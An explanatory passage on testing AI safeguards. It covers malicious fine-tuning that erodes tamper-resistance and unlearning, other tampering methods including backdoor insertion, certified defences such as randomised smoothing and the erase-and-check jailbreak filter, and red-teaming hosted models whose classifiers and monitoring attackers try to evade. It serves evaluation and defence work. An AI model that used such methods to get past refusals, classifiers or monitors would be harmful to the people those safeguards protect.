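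A strong test can also stop too soon. Some developers train models to resist malicious fine-tuning, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training continues. An attacker who has the weights chooses how long to train, so a tester who stops after a fixed number of steps may measure only how long the defence delays the attack. It is better to continue until the harmful score stops rising, and then repeat the run with different settings. The tester should also check the model's general abilities, because tampering that makes the model incoherent reveals little about what an attacker could do with a working one.

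Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also lists steering, editing, pruning, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), distillation (training another model on its outputs), merging with other models and inserting backdoors. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning has to argue that the other methods would not be stronger attacks.

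Unlearned models offer a partial check on the tester's skill, because the original model's score is known. Tampering brought the representation-rerouting model back to 66%, close to the original 70%, but brought the random-misdirection model back to only 57%. Either the attack on the second model was too weak or the training had destroyed some of the knowledge, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. To resolve this, a tester could hide a capability without destroying it, much as Zimmermann and colleagues planted weaknesses in image classifiers, and see whether fine-tuning recovers it fully.

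### Limits with a proof

Certified robustness relies on a proof rather than on the tester's skill. The designer specifies a class of changes to the input and proves that none of them can alter the result, however skilled the attacker.

For images, a common method is randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and gives the most frequent label as its answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most frequent label has a probability p above one half, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

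R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Designers have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a small, stated chance of error. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually changes the pixels by much more than 1.16 in total. The proof does not cover that change, although a person might barely notice it.

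A filter called erase-and-check offers a similar guarantee for text. To guard against text added to the end of a request, it checks the complete input, then the input without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the request if any version looks harmful. If an attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request. So if the underlying filter recognises 95% of a set of harmful requests in their plain form, at most 5% of the set can get through, whatever the attacker adds within that limit.

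The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, and the checks it requires increase false alarms. With d = 20, the filter makes 21 checks. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and these errors were independent, the filter would block 19% of harmless requests. The actual share would be lower, because the 21 versions are nearly identical and their errors would overlap, but it would still grow with d.

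A fine-tuning test covers far more kinds of attack than either of these proofs, because someone who can retrain the model can achieve nearly everything an attacker could achieve with a prompt. But it guarantees nothing about attacks the tester failed to find.

### When the limit is too high to be useful

A valid limit may be too pessimistic to guide a decision. The representation-rerouting model scored 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% after tampering. For a model that people can download, 66% is the relevant figure. For a hosted model that accepts only text, that figure would make unlearning look almost completely ineffective, although five prompt attacks recovered hardly any of the knowledge. The true limit for such a model is probably between the two figures, but a developer cannot tell where from the tampering test.

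The problem is worse for refusals. If fine-tuning removes refusals from almost any model, a weight-access test gives an upper limit near 100% both for a hosted model that can be jailbroken in ten minutes and for one that resists expert attacks for weeks, so it can't help a developer choose between the two models' safeguards.

A capability ceiling is more useful, but mainly when it is low. If a model can't give dangerous help even after skilled fine-tuning, the quality of its safeguards matters much less. If it can, the developer still has to find out how well the safeguards hold, which the worst-case test doesn't measure.

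Tests on bare weights also leave out the protections around a hosted model, such as input and output classifiers, monitoring and account bans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such controls make flaws in closed models harder to find. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that the company still hosts. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that this allows more misuse than text access alone but less than releasing the weights, because the company can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw access.

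A developer can get a tighter limit for a hosted system by assuming that only one layer of protection fails. It could fine-tune a copy of the model to comply with everything, put the usual classifiers around it, and let red-teamers attack the combination. If they got harmful answers to 3% of requests, 3% would be an upper limit for the real system, where the model's own refusals would stop some attempts. The limit would hold only if the red-teamers were at least as good at evading the classifiers as real attackers. The developer could also leave the monitoring on without enforcing bans, and count how many flags each red-teamer triggered before the first success.
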